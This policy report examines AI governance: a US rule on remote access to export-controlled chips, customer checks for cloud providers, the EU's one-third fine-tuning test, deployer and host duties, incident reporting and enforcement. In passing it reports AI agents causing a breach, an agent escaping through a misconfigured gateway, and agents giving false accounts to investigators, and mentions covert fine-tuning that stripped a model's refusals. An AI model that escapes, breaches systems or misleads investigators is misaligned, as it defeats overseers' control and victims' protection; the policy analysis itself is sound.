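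The duty can also fall on the data centre's operator. Suppose a Malaysian operator lawfully buys 5,000 H100s to serve local banks and a year later rents 1,000 of them to a Chinese company. The chips stay where they are, but the bureau treats the change of use as a transfer that needs a licence. This applies even if the operator played no part in importing the chips. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that there is no exception for overseas data centres run by American companies.

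The rule exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, such as those that rank products for an online shop, if the exporter reports the arrangement. A system that also generates text or images does not qualify.

A separate part of the rule requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever the chips are for. Recipients with an American parent company are exempt if the supplier sends the bureau monthly reports. These must include the end user, the number of chips and their processing performance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

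### Checking the customer's customers

Under the new rule, a chip seller must obtain information about the data centre's know-your-customer checks and be able to give it to the bureau. Those checks must establish whether anyone in a restricted country directly or indirectly owns or controls a customer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that if the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the law presumes that the seller knew of a prohibited use.

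The checks can also extend to a customer's own clients. A Singaporean start-up with no Chinese owners might rent 2,000 chips to train a model for a Chinese company. The restriction would apply if the chip seller or data centre knew of this, and also if the start-up merely provided models to the Chinese company. Data centres may have to change their contracts to get such information from their customers, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026).

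Even if a sale needs no licence, the supplier must warn the buyer that a licence will be needed if the chips are later used to serve restricted companies above the limit, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026).

### How much computing is 12 million units?

The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. BIS calculates a chip's TPP by multiplying its top speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each number it works with. For an H100:

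989.5 × 16 = 15,832

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The result is the same with 8-bit numbers, because the chip's higher speed cancels out the smaller number of bits.

TPP measures speed, so the threshold depends on how much hardware a customer can use at once, not on how long the customer uses it. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s perform about 3 × 10¹⁷ operations per second. They would take more than ten years to reach the 10²⁶ operations in the American state laws and about a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵.

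| Measure | Threshold or size | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters under Executive Order 14110 and SB 1047 | 10²⁰ operations per second | 100,000 |
| Earlier example of a frontier training run | 10²⁶ operations in 58 days | 50,000 |
| AI Diffusion Rule, yearly allowance for each customer | 26.9 million TPP | 1,700 |
| November 2026 rule | 12 million TPP | 758 |

The AI Diffusion Rule was a Biden-era plan to license chip exports worldwide. The Trump administration never enforced it and has now formally repealed it. The Diffusion Rule allowed each customer more than twice as much computing without a licence as the new rule does.

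A threshold of 758 chips is much too low to identify frontier training runs, since it is about 1.5% of the number in the example. It makes more sense for export control. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours for the main training of its V3 model, released in December 2024. Its chips had the same top speed as H100s but slower connections. With 758 of them, the training would have taken about five months. A limit set at the size of a frontier run would have let Chinese companies rent enough computing power to train many such models.

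Data centres that share work over a network count as one under the rule, so an operator can't avoid the limit by dividing a customer's chips between two linked sites. But Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that it is unclear whether an operator must add together the chips used by separate restricted customers. If two unrelated Chinese companies rented 500 H100s each, they would exceed the limit together but not individually.

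### Ninety days to get a licence

Data centres that were already providing a "significant volume" of computing to restricted companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence if they want to continue. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer stresses that applying by then is not enough. An operator could apply in December, hear nothing for three months, and have to choose between cutting off its customers and risking future export restrictions.

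The rule doesn't define "significant volume" for this purpose, though the bureau seems to mean the 12 million threshold. WilmerHale also point out that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition these licences would be exceptions to. These are serious drafting faults in a rule that gives companies so little time.

### Did the bureau have the power to do this?

The bureau's past positions make the rule harder to defend legally. For years it told companies that its rules didn't cover cloud computing, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would hardly have been necessary if the bureau already had power over cloud computing. WilmerHale concludes that it isn't clear whether the statute allows every part of the rule.

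The bureau has a reasonable answer to at least part of this. It can regulate what foreign buyers do with controlled chips, and its regulations define a transfer within a country to include a change in the item's end use. On that view, the rule regulates the use of a chip, not the sale of a service. But it is a stretch to say that an operator transfers a chip every time a different customer logs in. A court might also consider that the bureau asked Congress for this authority and Congress has not yet granted it. Companies may have trouble getting a court to decide, because the 2018 export-control statute exempts the bureau's decisions from most ordinary judicial review.

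BIS's claims about the past are harder to defend. A rule from October 2023 restricts exporting chips "for an entity" with its headquarters in China. BIS now says that the rule has always covered a data centre abroad if a restricted company used more than half of the centre's computing power, and that companies in violation should report themselves. Morrison Foerster call these claims "contestable". Punishing past rentals under the new interpretation would be unfair, because BIS had not stated it clearly when operators signed their contracts and, according to National Law Review, had said in 2025 that it would not enforce restrictions on such services.

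The half-of-capacity test can also allow far more chips than the new limit. In November, Nvidia told data centre operators that at least 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms' remote access*. A data centre with 10,000 H100s could meet that condition while renting 4,900 of them to Chinese customers, more than six times the number the new rule allows without a licence.

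### Export control is not model safety

The rule imposes detailed duties on companies that rent out computing power, which some had long doubted governments would do. These companies must identify their customers, find out who owns those customers, count the chips each customer uses and sometimes refuse service. The rule also applies to foreign companies with no office in the United States, because they need American chips.

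The US remote access rule is meant to stop companies from getting around existing export restrictions, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) mentions weapons of mass destruction and cyberattacks, but as things that foreign rivals might pursue with the help of AI. A supplier needs a licence to rent 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company training a weather forecasting model, but not to rent 50,000 to an American company training a model capable of designing pathogens. No provider has to check whether the American company has tested its model.

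The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because chips installed there have not been exported. A Chinese company that loses access to chips in Malaysia could apparently rent chips in Texas, unless sanctions or another law prevented it.

None of the main AI safety laws fills this gap. The EU's AI Act puts duties on those who develop, supply and use models and systems, and a company that only rents out computing power does none of these things. It may have to share information with the maker of a high-risk system if it supplies tools or services for that system, but the rules on high-risk systems do not yet apply. California, New York and Illinois regulate frontier developers. Google and Microsoft can have duties under these laws as model developers, but not as cloud providers.

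The EU's NIS2 Directive of 2022 requires cloud providers to manage cybersecurity risks and report significant incidents, with an early warning within 24 hours. These duties could help protect a developer's model weights from theft. But the directive focuses on attacks on the provider's own service. If a customer's AI agents used rented machines to attack another company, the provider's service might be unaffected, and the provider might have nothing to report.

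A safety rule could reuse the customer checks in the November rule with a higher threshold and no exemption for American customers. Suppose a customer asked to rent 20,000 H100s, enough to pass the American threshold in about five months. The provider would verify who owned the customer and ask the regulator whether the customer had registered as a frontier developer. If not, the provider would ask what the computing was for, record the answer and tell the regulator. The provider would not have to judge the model, and a company running a popular chatbot could explain its use in a short letter. This modest duty would make it much harder for a developer to train a frontier model without any authority knowing.

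### Confidentiality

Customers most readily object that they rent computers on the understanding that nobody will look at what they store or run on them. A developer's data and code may be worth more than anything else it owns, and a hospital is legally required to protect its patients' records. Egan and Heim accept that intrusive checks would provoke a backlash, and compare the problem to the FBI's 2016 dispute with Apple over access to a locked iPhone.

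They reply that the provider needs only information it already has or can easily get. It counts chip-hours for billing, and customers give their banks the same details about their owners. Microsoft showed in September 2025 that a provider can act on such information. It withdrew some cloud and AI services from a unit of Israel's defence ministry after the *Guardian* reported that the unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft said it had reviewed its own business records without reading the customer's data.

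However, Microsoft began that review because of a newspaper report, not because its billing records had revealed the surveillance. A rule limited to customers' identities and the amount of computing they rent protects confidentiality but will miss any misuse that looks like ordinary business. That limitation is acceptable for a duty meant to find unregistered frontier developers, because the size of their rentals identifies them. The rule would not be enough if lawmakers expected providers to detect dangerous uses of computing in general.

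Quantities can be sensitive too. Competitors who saw a record that a developer had just rented 60,000 chips for three months would know when to expect a new model. A regulator that collects these records will need to limit who can read them and penalise leaks.

### Moving to another country

Egan and Heim warned that if the United States alone imposed strict rules, customers who valued privacy might move to countries with looser ones, and American providers might lose their lead. The government would then know less than before about who was training large models.

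Developers doing the largest training runs are less likely than ordinary cloud customers to move elsewhere to avoid a provider's checks. Egan and Heim cited an estimate of between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide with enough power for a large training run. American technology companies owned most of them, and only a minority had the necessary AI chips. A developer that wants 50,000 chips close together therefore has few places to go. It would also gain little by moving. It would escape the provider's check, but its own duties in California or Europe would still apply because they depend on where it offers the model, not where it trained it.

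The November rule also shows that the United States can impose checks on foreign data centres by controlling the supply of chips. Associated Press (2026) reported that Megaspeed International, a Singapore-based company that provides computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, is suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. If the suspicion is right, such checks are needed, but relying on Megaspeed to check its customers would have been useless, and the government would have needed inspectors or information from the chip seller.

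American influence over foreign data centres will shrink if other countries make chips that are good enough. Egan and Heim argued in 2023 that strict export rules give China more reason to develop such chips. A safety rule would depend less on American chips if other countries adopted it too. Egan and Heim suggest an international body like the Financial Action Task Force, which sets standards for how banks check their customers and lists countries that fail to meet them.

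### Cost

Checking customers is expensive for banks. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that American financial institutions spent $40.7 billion on complying with financial-crime rules in 2022. They expected checks on AI customers to cost far less because only a handful of companies would be above the threshold. Customers usually negotiate rentals of that size with a sales team, so the provider already finds out who they are to make sure it will get paid.

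They also expected nearly all customers to be far below the threshold and a few to be far above it. That was reasonable for training runs in 2023, but companies now rent thousands of chips just to run finished models. A lower threshold will cover more of these companies. At $2 per chip-hour, 758 H100s cost about $13 million a year, which many ordinary software companies could afford. Operators under the November rule must also keep count across all their linked sites and find out about their customers' customers, so their costs will probably be much higher than those in the 2023 proposal.

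A safety rule can avoid most of this cost by covering only very large rentals. A thorough check costing a hypothetical $100,000 would add less than 0.1% to the $140 million a developer might spend renting chips to reach 10²⁶ operations. Cost is therefore a weak argument against checking customers who rent 20,000 chips, though it is a good one against Commerce's 2024 proposal to identify every cloud customer.

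### Investors and rivals

A cloud provider may not be a neutral checker of AI developers. In October 2025 Microsoft said it held a stake of about 27% in OpenAI, worth roughly $135 billion, and that OpenAI had agreed to buy another $250 billion of its cloud services. Amazon and Google have each invested billions of dollars in Anthropic and rent it chips, and they also sell their own AI models.

A cloud provider that has invested in a developer has a reason to overlook the developer's problems. If reporting a mismatch in OpenAI's figures led to a delay that cut OpenAI's value by 2%, Microsoft's stake would lose about $2.7 billion at the 2025 valuation, far more than a $10 million fine for staying quiet. A provider that competes with a developer could use customer checks as a legal reason to demand details of the developer's plans. In January 2025, staff at the Federal Trade Commission, which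 enforces US competition law, reported that partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers could give the cloud companies access to sensitive technical and business information about the developers.

Limiting the provider's discretion would help with both problems. If the law specifies which figures to send to the regulator and when, a friendly provider has fewer chances to ignore problems and a hostile one has no excuse to ask for more. The provider could also separate the staff who handle the figures from those who build its own models, as banks separate advisers from traders. These measures wouldn't stop a provider from sending false figures, so the regulator would need to check them against other records occasionally.

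Cloud providers may need to share information to notice a customer that has divided its work between them, but competition law can make this difficult for rivals. Egan and Heim recommend official guidance on how to do it lawfully. American competition authorities have set an encouraging precedent by saying that companies can generally share information about cyber threats without breaking the law.

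### What the cloud companies want

Microsoft has publicly supported customer checks since 2023. Its policy paper that year, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, called for a know-your-customer scheme for advanced AI, and its president, Brad Smith, made the same case to the US Senate. Egan and Heim saw this as goodwill that the government could use, but wanted outside experts involved in case the industry captured its regulator. They were right to be cautious, because Microsoft already has large legal and compliance departments, so checks would cost it relatively less than they would cost a small competitor.

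Limits on sales have been much less popular. In January 2025 Ken Glueck, an executive at Oracle, described the coming AI Diffusion Rule as one of the most destructive ever to hit the American technology industry. Google told the White House in March 2025 that export rules placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud providers. Microsoft asked the Trump administration to drop the rule's chip limits for many countries but keep its security standards for data centres.

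The large providers are fairly consistent in accepting duties to know and protect their customers and resisting rules that would make them lose customers. A safety rule based on registration should therefore meet less opposition than the November rule, since providers would lose only customers that refused to identify themselves or register.

### Developers that own their data centres

Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centres, so customer checks would miss some of the most capable developers. SB 1047 had this weakness because its duties for computing clusters began only when a customer used the computers. The November rule has the same weakness, since a company that trains models only for itself doesn't give anyone else access.

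Egan and Heim suggested that large technology companies could monitor and record their own compute use, though they thought this would probably need new legal authority. Such records would help an inspector, but a company that wanted to hide a training run would control the evidence of it. Executive Order 14110 required owners to report large clusters whether or not they rented them out. That duty would be worth restoring, with a threshold below 100,000 H100s, because 50,000 can train a frontier model in two months.

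The regulator would still need an independent figure to check against the developer's report, and the chip seller could provide it. Under the November rule, the bureau already receives monthly reports on how many advanced chips go to American-owned companies in five countries, how powerful the chips are and who will use them. Congress could require the same reports for large deliveries inside the United States. These would show how much computing power a developer owned but not how it was used, so the regulator would also need the power to inspect. A developer that had bought 100,000 chips but reported training runs that accounted for only 30,000 would then have to explain how it was using the rest.

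## What should fall on those who modify, host or use a model?

A law that makes the original developer test a model is based on the assumption that people will use roughly the same model, but downstream developers can change it. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a developer trains its model to refuse requests for advice on chemical weapons, and another company then overrides that training. The original developer has met its duties, but the safeguard is gone. Other modifications make a model more capable, which can create dangers that didn't exist when the original developer ran its tests.

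Downstream developers include hobbyists, universities, banks and some criminals, so a duty that suits a multinational bank could be impossible for a student to carry out. The number of downstream developers is also growing quickly. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, which lets customers modify models, grew from over 1,000 customer organisations in early 2023 to over 18,000 late that year.

### Three ways to deal with modifications

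Governments could regulate downstream developers directly, for example by making them register, test the modified model and report incidents. A regulator could then act against a dangerous modification without relying on the original developer. But Williams and colleagues warn that such rules would cover a great many small firms, some of which would leave the market or ignore the rules. The quality of safety work might also fall. Few people know how to write a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use, and regulators would have less time to read each one.

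The law could instead require the original developer to guard against what others might do to its model. Before release, the developer would try risky modifications itself and leave a margin of safety for those it had not thought of. If customers reach the model through an API, it could also check who they are, and limit and monitor their fine-tuning. Many developers say they already do some of this, but they can't foresee everything. For example, researchers covertly fine-tuned GPT-4 through an API so that it would act on harmful instructions. A developer responsible for its customers' modifications might also forbid them or store everyone's conversations for long periods. And if the rules applied only to original developers, a company forbidden to train on certain data could set up a subsidiary to fine-tune the model on that data.

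A third possibility is to pass no new rules and instead clarify how negligence law applies or publish voluntary guidance. This costs little, and negligence law can cover dangers that nobody predicted. But injured people would still struggle to prove that a modification caused the harm, and small firms might never read the guidance.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance now and requiring original developers to consider likely modifications when they assess risks. Governments would meanwhile monitor the harm that modified models cause and regulate some downstream developers directly if the harm continued. The main advantage of this sequence is that it starts with a few well-resourced companies. Direct regulation would apply only to developers who modify an already regulated model and who either knowingly change its safeguards in a significant way or have some other reason to believe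 that the risk might now be unacceptable. They would have to register and show that the risk was still acceptable or that they had added safeguards.

This plan is sensible, but such harm is so hard to prove that waiting for evidence of it could take a long time. The test also misses accidents. If the hospital's software supplier weakens a model's refusals without noticing, it has not knowingly altered anything and has no reason to suspect a problem. A light duty would help here. Anyone who modifies a regulated model and offers it to others could be required to run the original developer's safety tests before and after the change, and the developer could be required to make those tests available.

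### The one-third test in Europe

Under the AI Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into another, but the Act doesn't specify how much fine-tuning that takes. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), anyone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, a modification counts as significant if it used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original.

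The 100-billion-parameter model from the earlier example took 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and the line for it is at 2 × 10²⁴. The hospital's supplier fine-tunes the model on 5,000 discharge letters of 1,000 tokens each, going through them three times. Another firm, which wants a model for medical research, trains the same original on 4 trillion tokens of scientific text.

| | Extra tokens | Extra operations | Share of original training | Provider of a new model? |
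|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital's supplier | 15 million | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 0.00015% | No |
| Medical research firm | 4 trillion | 2.4 × 10²⁴ | 40% | Yes |

The supplier would need over 200,000 times as much computing to reach the threshold. It is still the provider of an AI system, as CMS's *General-purpose AI models* explains, but it has no duties as the provider of a model. The research firm has those duties, though only for its modification. It must document its changes and new training data, publish a summary of that data and have a copyright policy for it.

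The duties are much heavier if the original model has systemic risk. The European Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, so the modifier must notify the Commission, assess the risks and report serious incidents. Few companies will modify a model enough to take on these duties. If training the original took 3 × 10²⁵ operations, the modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵, which costs about $14 million at the prices used earlier. That is enough to train a new model that the law would presume to have systemic risk.

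If the original developer keeps its computing figures secret, a customer that modifies the model could become a provider at a lower line. When the modifier doesn't know how much computing the original took and can't estimate it, the line becomes a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model without systemic risk, that is about 3.3 × 10²² operations, 60 times lower than the line in the example.

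The Commission first considered a fixed threshold of about 3 × 10²¹ operations, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU Commission consultation on draft general purpose AI guidelines*. The model in the example would reach that threshold after training on 5 billion extra tokens, compared with 3.3 trillion under the final test. A fixed threshold would also have treated firms unequally, because training a larger model on the same data takes more computing.

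If a model's original developer has clearly excluded the EU market, a company that builds the model into a product and sells the product there counts as the model's provider, even if it hasn't modified the model. A small software firm could then have duties for a model whose training it knows nothing about.

The American state laws have no equivalent of the one-third test. They appear to leave it unclear whether a company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's frontier model becomes a frontier developer.

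### Does computing track the danger of a modification?

The amount of computing a modification uses is a poor guide to how dangerous it is. Removing a model's refusals may take no more data than the supplier's letters. Each modification would then use about 9 × 10¹⁸ operations, or roughly $12 of chip time, and the one-third test treats them alike. The test also ignores changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to new tools or letting it reason for longer.

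The Commission's best argument is that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such an extensive modification will change the systemic risk. This is plausible and implies that the developer should foresee smaller modifications, including attempts to remove the model's safeguards. The original developer would then remain responsible for these smaller modifications, much as Williams and colleagues recommend. This works fairly well while the developer controls access to the model, but a developer that publishes the weights can't stop the modifications it foresees.

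The one-third test is only an indication, and Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that other significant changes could also make a modifier a provider. A company that stripped the safeguards from a model with systemic risk has arguably changed that risk significantly. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* says modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they use more than a third of the computing used to train the original model. If the company used less than that and relied on the FAQ, it would think it had no duties.

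Orrick also points out that the guidelines don't say whether successive modifications count together towards the threshold. A firm could retrain a model three times, each time using 15% of the original computing, and argue that it never crossed the threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found that none of the three jurisdictions it examined had an independent technical way to verify the computing that companies report.

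One alternative is to sort modifications by kind. Sun and colleagues describe a proposal by Philipp Hacker and Matthias Holweg that treats system prompts and minor fine-tuning as insubstantial, and jailbreaking and substantial fine-tuning as substantial. This would cover the removal of safeguards, even when that takes few resources. People would still disagree about which fine-tuning is minor, but they would at least be arguing about what the modification does.

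The Commission could also designate individual models. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that it could designate ESM3, a leading protein-design model trained with only a tenth of the threshold amount of computing. The Commission could in principle designate a modified model too, but it would first have to know that the model existed.

A newer EU rule bans AI systems made to produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, regardless of how much computing went into them. Providers had until 2 December 2026 to comply, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The ban also covers systems sold without reasonable measures to prevent such images, and deployers who use a system to make them. Someone who fine-tunes an image model with little computing and sells it as a "nudifier" app therefore breaks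 the law, despite being far below the one-third line. Basing a rule on purpose suits products with an obvious illegal purpose. It would be harder to do for a model that is good at finding software flaws, since both attackers and defenders want that ability.

### What deployers must do, and from when

Article 26 of the AI Act requires deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, train their staff, arrange human oversight and monitor how the system performs, as Teichmann summarises. They must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months and stop using it if it breaks the rules or poses a risk. A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities.

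If the hospital's assistant counted as high-risk, the hospital would need a pharmacist with the training and authority to overrule the assistant's dose recommendations. The hospital would also have to report any serious overdose to the software supplier and the regulator.

None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and education, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety laws. Medical devices are in the second group, so the hospital's duties would probably begin in August 2028. Until then, the hospital would have to report a wrong dose only if another law, such as the rules on medical devices, required it. The EU reasonably wanted time to finish the technical standards, but patients will use these systems in the meantime.

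Systems already in service on those dates come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. A hospital could therefore install an assistant in July 2028 and avoid the duties by refusing major updates, even ones that would make it safer. Mayer Brown considers the new dates' effect on public authorities unclear, which could matter to publicly run hospitals.

Whether a deployer has these duties depends heavily on how the provider describes the product. Under the Commission's draft guidance of May 2026, a system that its provider presents as broadly applicable counts as high-risk unless the provider rules out high-risk uses. A provider could forbid medical decisions in the manual, knowing that hospitals will use the product for them anyway. A hospital that did so might then take on the provider's duties.

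A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) suggests that some deployers will avoid becoming providers by changing a system's behaviour with prompts instead of fine-tuning, even when the effect is the same. A test based on what the system does after the change would be harder to avoid.

### What a deployer can see

The hospital knows things the developer cannot, such as whether the patient recovered and whether the nurse checked the dose. But if the assistant uses a model through an API, the hospital may not know which version of the model answered a question, or that another hospital had the same problem last week.

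Suppose one answer in 20,000 contains a dangerous dosing error, and the hospital's staff ask 10,000 questions a month. The hospital's six months of logs will contain about three such errors, and each may look like an ordinary slip. Forty such hospitals together would see about 20 a month, enough for the supplier or the developer to notice a pattern. So the deployer's most useful duty is to send its reports to the supplier or the developer, which it can do without understanding how the model works.

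A deployer can also detect some changes from outside. The hospital could ask the assistant the same 200 dosing questions every week and compare its answers with a pharmacist's. If it normally gets two wrong and one week gets ten wrong, something has probably changed. The hospital can then suspend the assistant and ask the supplier what happened. The supplier could write the questions once for all its customers, so even a small clinic could afford the check.

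These tests only catch mistakes that somebody thought to look for. A hospital's tests wouldn't show that the model had become willing to help with a weapon, because no hospital would test for that. Companies further up the supply chain should remain responsible for testing for dangers unrelated to a deployer's work.

### Models that nobody can recall

Open-weight models are the hardest case. The developer can't take back copies that people have downloaded, and someone running a model on their own computer has no account for a cloud provider to check. A model with 30 billion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 15 gigabytes, which fits on a good gaming graphics card. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that many duties they would give the original developer, such as monitoring use, are impractical once the weights are public.

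The AI Act exempts these developers from some paperwork if the licence is truly free and open. They don't have to write technical documentation or, if they are based outside the EU, appoint a representative there. The exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. Developers of those models must assess and reduce the risks throughout the model's life, but they can't repair copies on other people's computers.

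An open-weight developer's most important duty therefore comes before release. It should assume that someone will remove the safeguards, so it should fine-tune the model, test what the model can then do, and withhold the weights if those capabilities are too dangerous. After release, it can still publish warnings and corrected versions, but nobody has to act on them.

Open weights let a deployer such as a hospital keep patient records in the building and decide when the model changes. But the hospital or its supplier then has to watch for warnings and install corrections, since nobody else can. A law could reasonably require this of anyone who uses an open-weight model in high-risk work. Such a law wouldn't stop a criminal with a private copy. Criminal law applies only after that person has done something illegal, so preventing the harm depends on the developer's decision before release and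 on how well potential victims protect themselves.

### Sites that host models and services that resell them

A separate company often distributes the developer's model to unknown users. Under the Commission's guidelines, the provider is the developer that uploads its model to an online repository, not the repository's operator. Williams and colleagues leave open whether hosts should have their own duties.

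A host such as Hugging Face can see who uploaded a model, how they describe it and how often people download it. It can remove the model from its site, but not from the computers of people who have downloaded it. Requiring the host to test every model would be unreasonable. At an hour per model, testing 900,000 models would take about 500 people a year.

Some narrower duties seem practical for hosts. A host could record which original model each upload came from and remove a model when a regulator ordered it to. It could also warn registered users who had downloaded a version later found to be dangerous, which is the closest that open weights allow to a product recall. Removing every model with altered safeguards would go too far, because researchers study such models to learn how safeguards fail. The host could instead verify users' identities before letting them download these models. The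 Commission considers reasonable checks of this kind compatible with an open-source licence.

Cloud services that resell models have much more control than hosts. They run the model on their own servers and charge customers for each request, so they can filter requests, replace a faulty version or cut off a customer. A developer that has published the weights may have no contract with the reseller and may not know who the customers are. Only the reseller can then apply the controls that a developer applies to a model behind its own API.

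European law doesn't clearly reflect this. Offering a model through a cloud service can count as placing it on the market, but the provider is normally whoever developed the model or had it developed. A company that only resells someone else's model therefore appears to have no duties as a model provider. It would make sense to require large resellers to check their biggest customers, filter dangerous requests, announce version changes and report incidents. Williams and colleagues worry that such monitoring could lead companies to store conversations for long periods. A reseller can limit that by filtering automatically and keeping only flagged exchanges.

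### Incident reports from outside the frontier companies

Reporting laws aimed at frontier developers miss incidents that those developers never hear about. The Citizens and Technology Lab, a research group at Cornell University, made this case in October 2026 in response to New York's RAISE Act. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that reports should come from the whole supply chain, because developers of open-weight models often can't observe what happens to their models. They cite research from the University of Toronto showing that publicly available models run on local computers could power a self-spreading worm.

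Matias and Zhang also want laws to consider how autonomously an AI acts, where people use it and which tools it has, because computing thresholds are little help in judging agents. These criteria are better signs of what an agent might do, but difficult to use as a threshold for heavy duties, since even a student's homework assistant may act on its own and browse the web. They work better for deciding which incidents people should report, because by then there is a particular event to describe.

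Under New York's RAISE Act, members of the public, as well as frontier developers, will be able to report critical safety incidents, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*. A hospital or a model host could therefore report one. However, the Act's definition covers only frontier models and mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, so an attack by a smaller open-weight model would not qualify.

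Outsiders often can't identify the model involved in an incident. The July breach of Hugging Face became public five days before OpenAI revealed that its agents had caused it (Arnold and Llerena, 2026, *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*). A reporting form should therefore accept "unknown" as the model's name and ask for details a victim can supply, such as the time, the systems affected and the network records. The network records matter because an agent's own account of what it did may be false. Matias and Zhang warn that training can reward models for misleading investigators.

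Matias and Zhang want common standards for these reports, a system that makes reporting easy, and rules on conflicts of interest. An independent body could collect the reports. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) proposed that Congress create a voluntary national hub for AI incidents, and two years later members of Congress are still introducing bills on federal reporting. A voluntary hub would suit victims and small deployers, who have little reason to hide an incident but may not have time for a long form. It would work less well for resellers and large deployers, because they could lose customers by reporting. The law could require resellers and large deployers to report, since there are few of them and they know enough about the AI they run.

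## How can these duties be enforced?

Breaking a safety duty often saves a company time or money, and the company usually knows far more about the breach than the regulator does. Enforcement therefore has to uncover breaches and make them cost more than they save. Most of the tools for this are new, and regulators have not yet used several of them.

| Instrument | Who is in charge | Known use by early December 2026 |
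|---|---|---|
| Registration | New York's DIGIT office, in the Department of Financial Services | Portal open since 10 November |
| Demands for information | European Commission; state attorneys general, under general powers | None public under the AI safety laws |
| Outside audits | Private auditors; Illinois's attorney general enforces the duty | None, as they start in 2028 |
| Whistleblower protection | Courts | None known under the AI safety laws |
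| Fines | State attorneys general; European Commission | None known under the AI safety laws |
| Withdrawal of a model | European Commission | None known under the AI Act |
| Cutting off computing power | No regulator, for safety breaches | None |
| Lawsuits | Courts | Several pending |

### Registration

Under the RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York without filing a disclosure statement and paying its share of the regulator's costs. According to the text on the New York State Senate website, the statement must list the company's offices, three contacts and, for a private company, everyone who owns 5% or more, and the developer must renew it at least every two years. The regulator will publish a list of developers that have filed, so a journalist or a rival can notice if a developer is missing.

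This duty works more like a business register than a licence, because the Act appears to give the office no power to refuse a developer whose test results look bad. A developer that doesn't file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after a hearing. That is $365,000 a year, or less than 0.1% of the revenue of the smallest company the duty covers. The state can take action against companies that don't register, but a spokeswoman gave no details, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026).

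### Powers to investigate

The European Commission has the strongest powers to investigate. Since August 2026, it has been able to demand documents from the developer of a general-purpose model, evaluate the model, and fine the developer if it refuses or gives misleading answers.

California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports, but LawAI notes that SB 53 does not let it require a technical investigation. If a developer reported that an agent had escaped through a misconfigured gateway, the office could not use SB 53 to find out how many other tests relied on the same gateway. The state's Department of Justice has general powers to investigate, but LawAI wants powers designed for AI incidents. These would let the office compel records and testimony, tell a developer which questions to investigate, examine the systems with outside experts and publish what it found. New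 York may not need a new statute for some of this, because its office can make rules requiring more information after an incident.

Companies do not always comply with regulators' demands for information. In October 2026, Arizona's attorney general asked a court to make the games company Roblox hand over documents about child safety, alleging that it had answered earlier requests incompletely, according to Crowell & Moring's *State AG News* (2026). An AI regulator will also need to be able to get court orders quickly, because the model it is investigating may be out of date within months.

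### Outside audits

According to Wilson Sonsini, from 2028 Illinois will require each large frontier developer to hire an independent auditor every year and show the auditor all the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report.

Law firms describe the scope of the audit differently. According to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), the auditor checks compliance with the Act's obligations and the developer's internal controls. DLA Piper (2026) quotes the statute as requiring an audit of compliance with the section on safety frameworks, which is narrower. On that reading, the auditor might not check whether the developer reported every incident to the state.

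On either reading, the auditor mostly checks whether a developer did what it promised. If the developer promised in its framework to test for knowledge of weapons and ran such a test, the auditor can confirm compliance even if the test was too easy. The auditor will still catch a developer that skipped the test, and no state requires anyone outside the company to check for that until 2028.

The developer also chooses its auditor. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* reports that the auditor can't have a financial interest in the developer beyond its fee, and that the fee can't depend on the result. But a strict auditor, like a strict hired evaluator, can still lose the client unless a regulator assigns the auditors.

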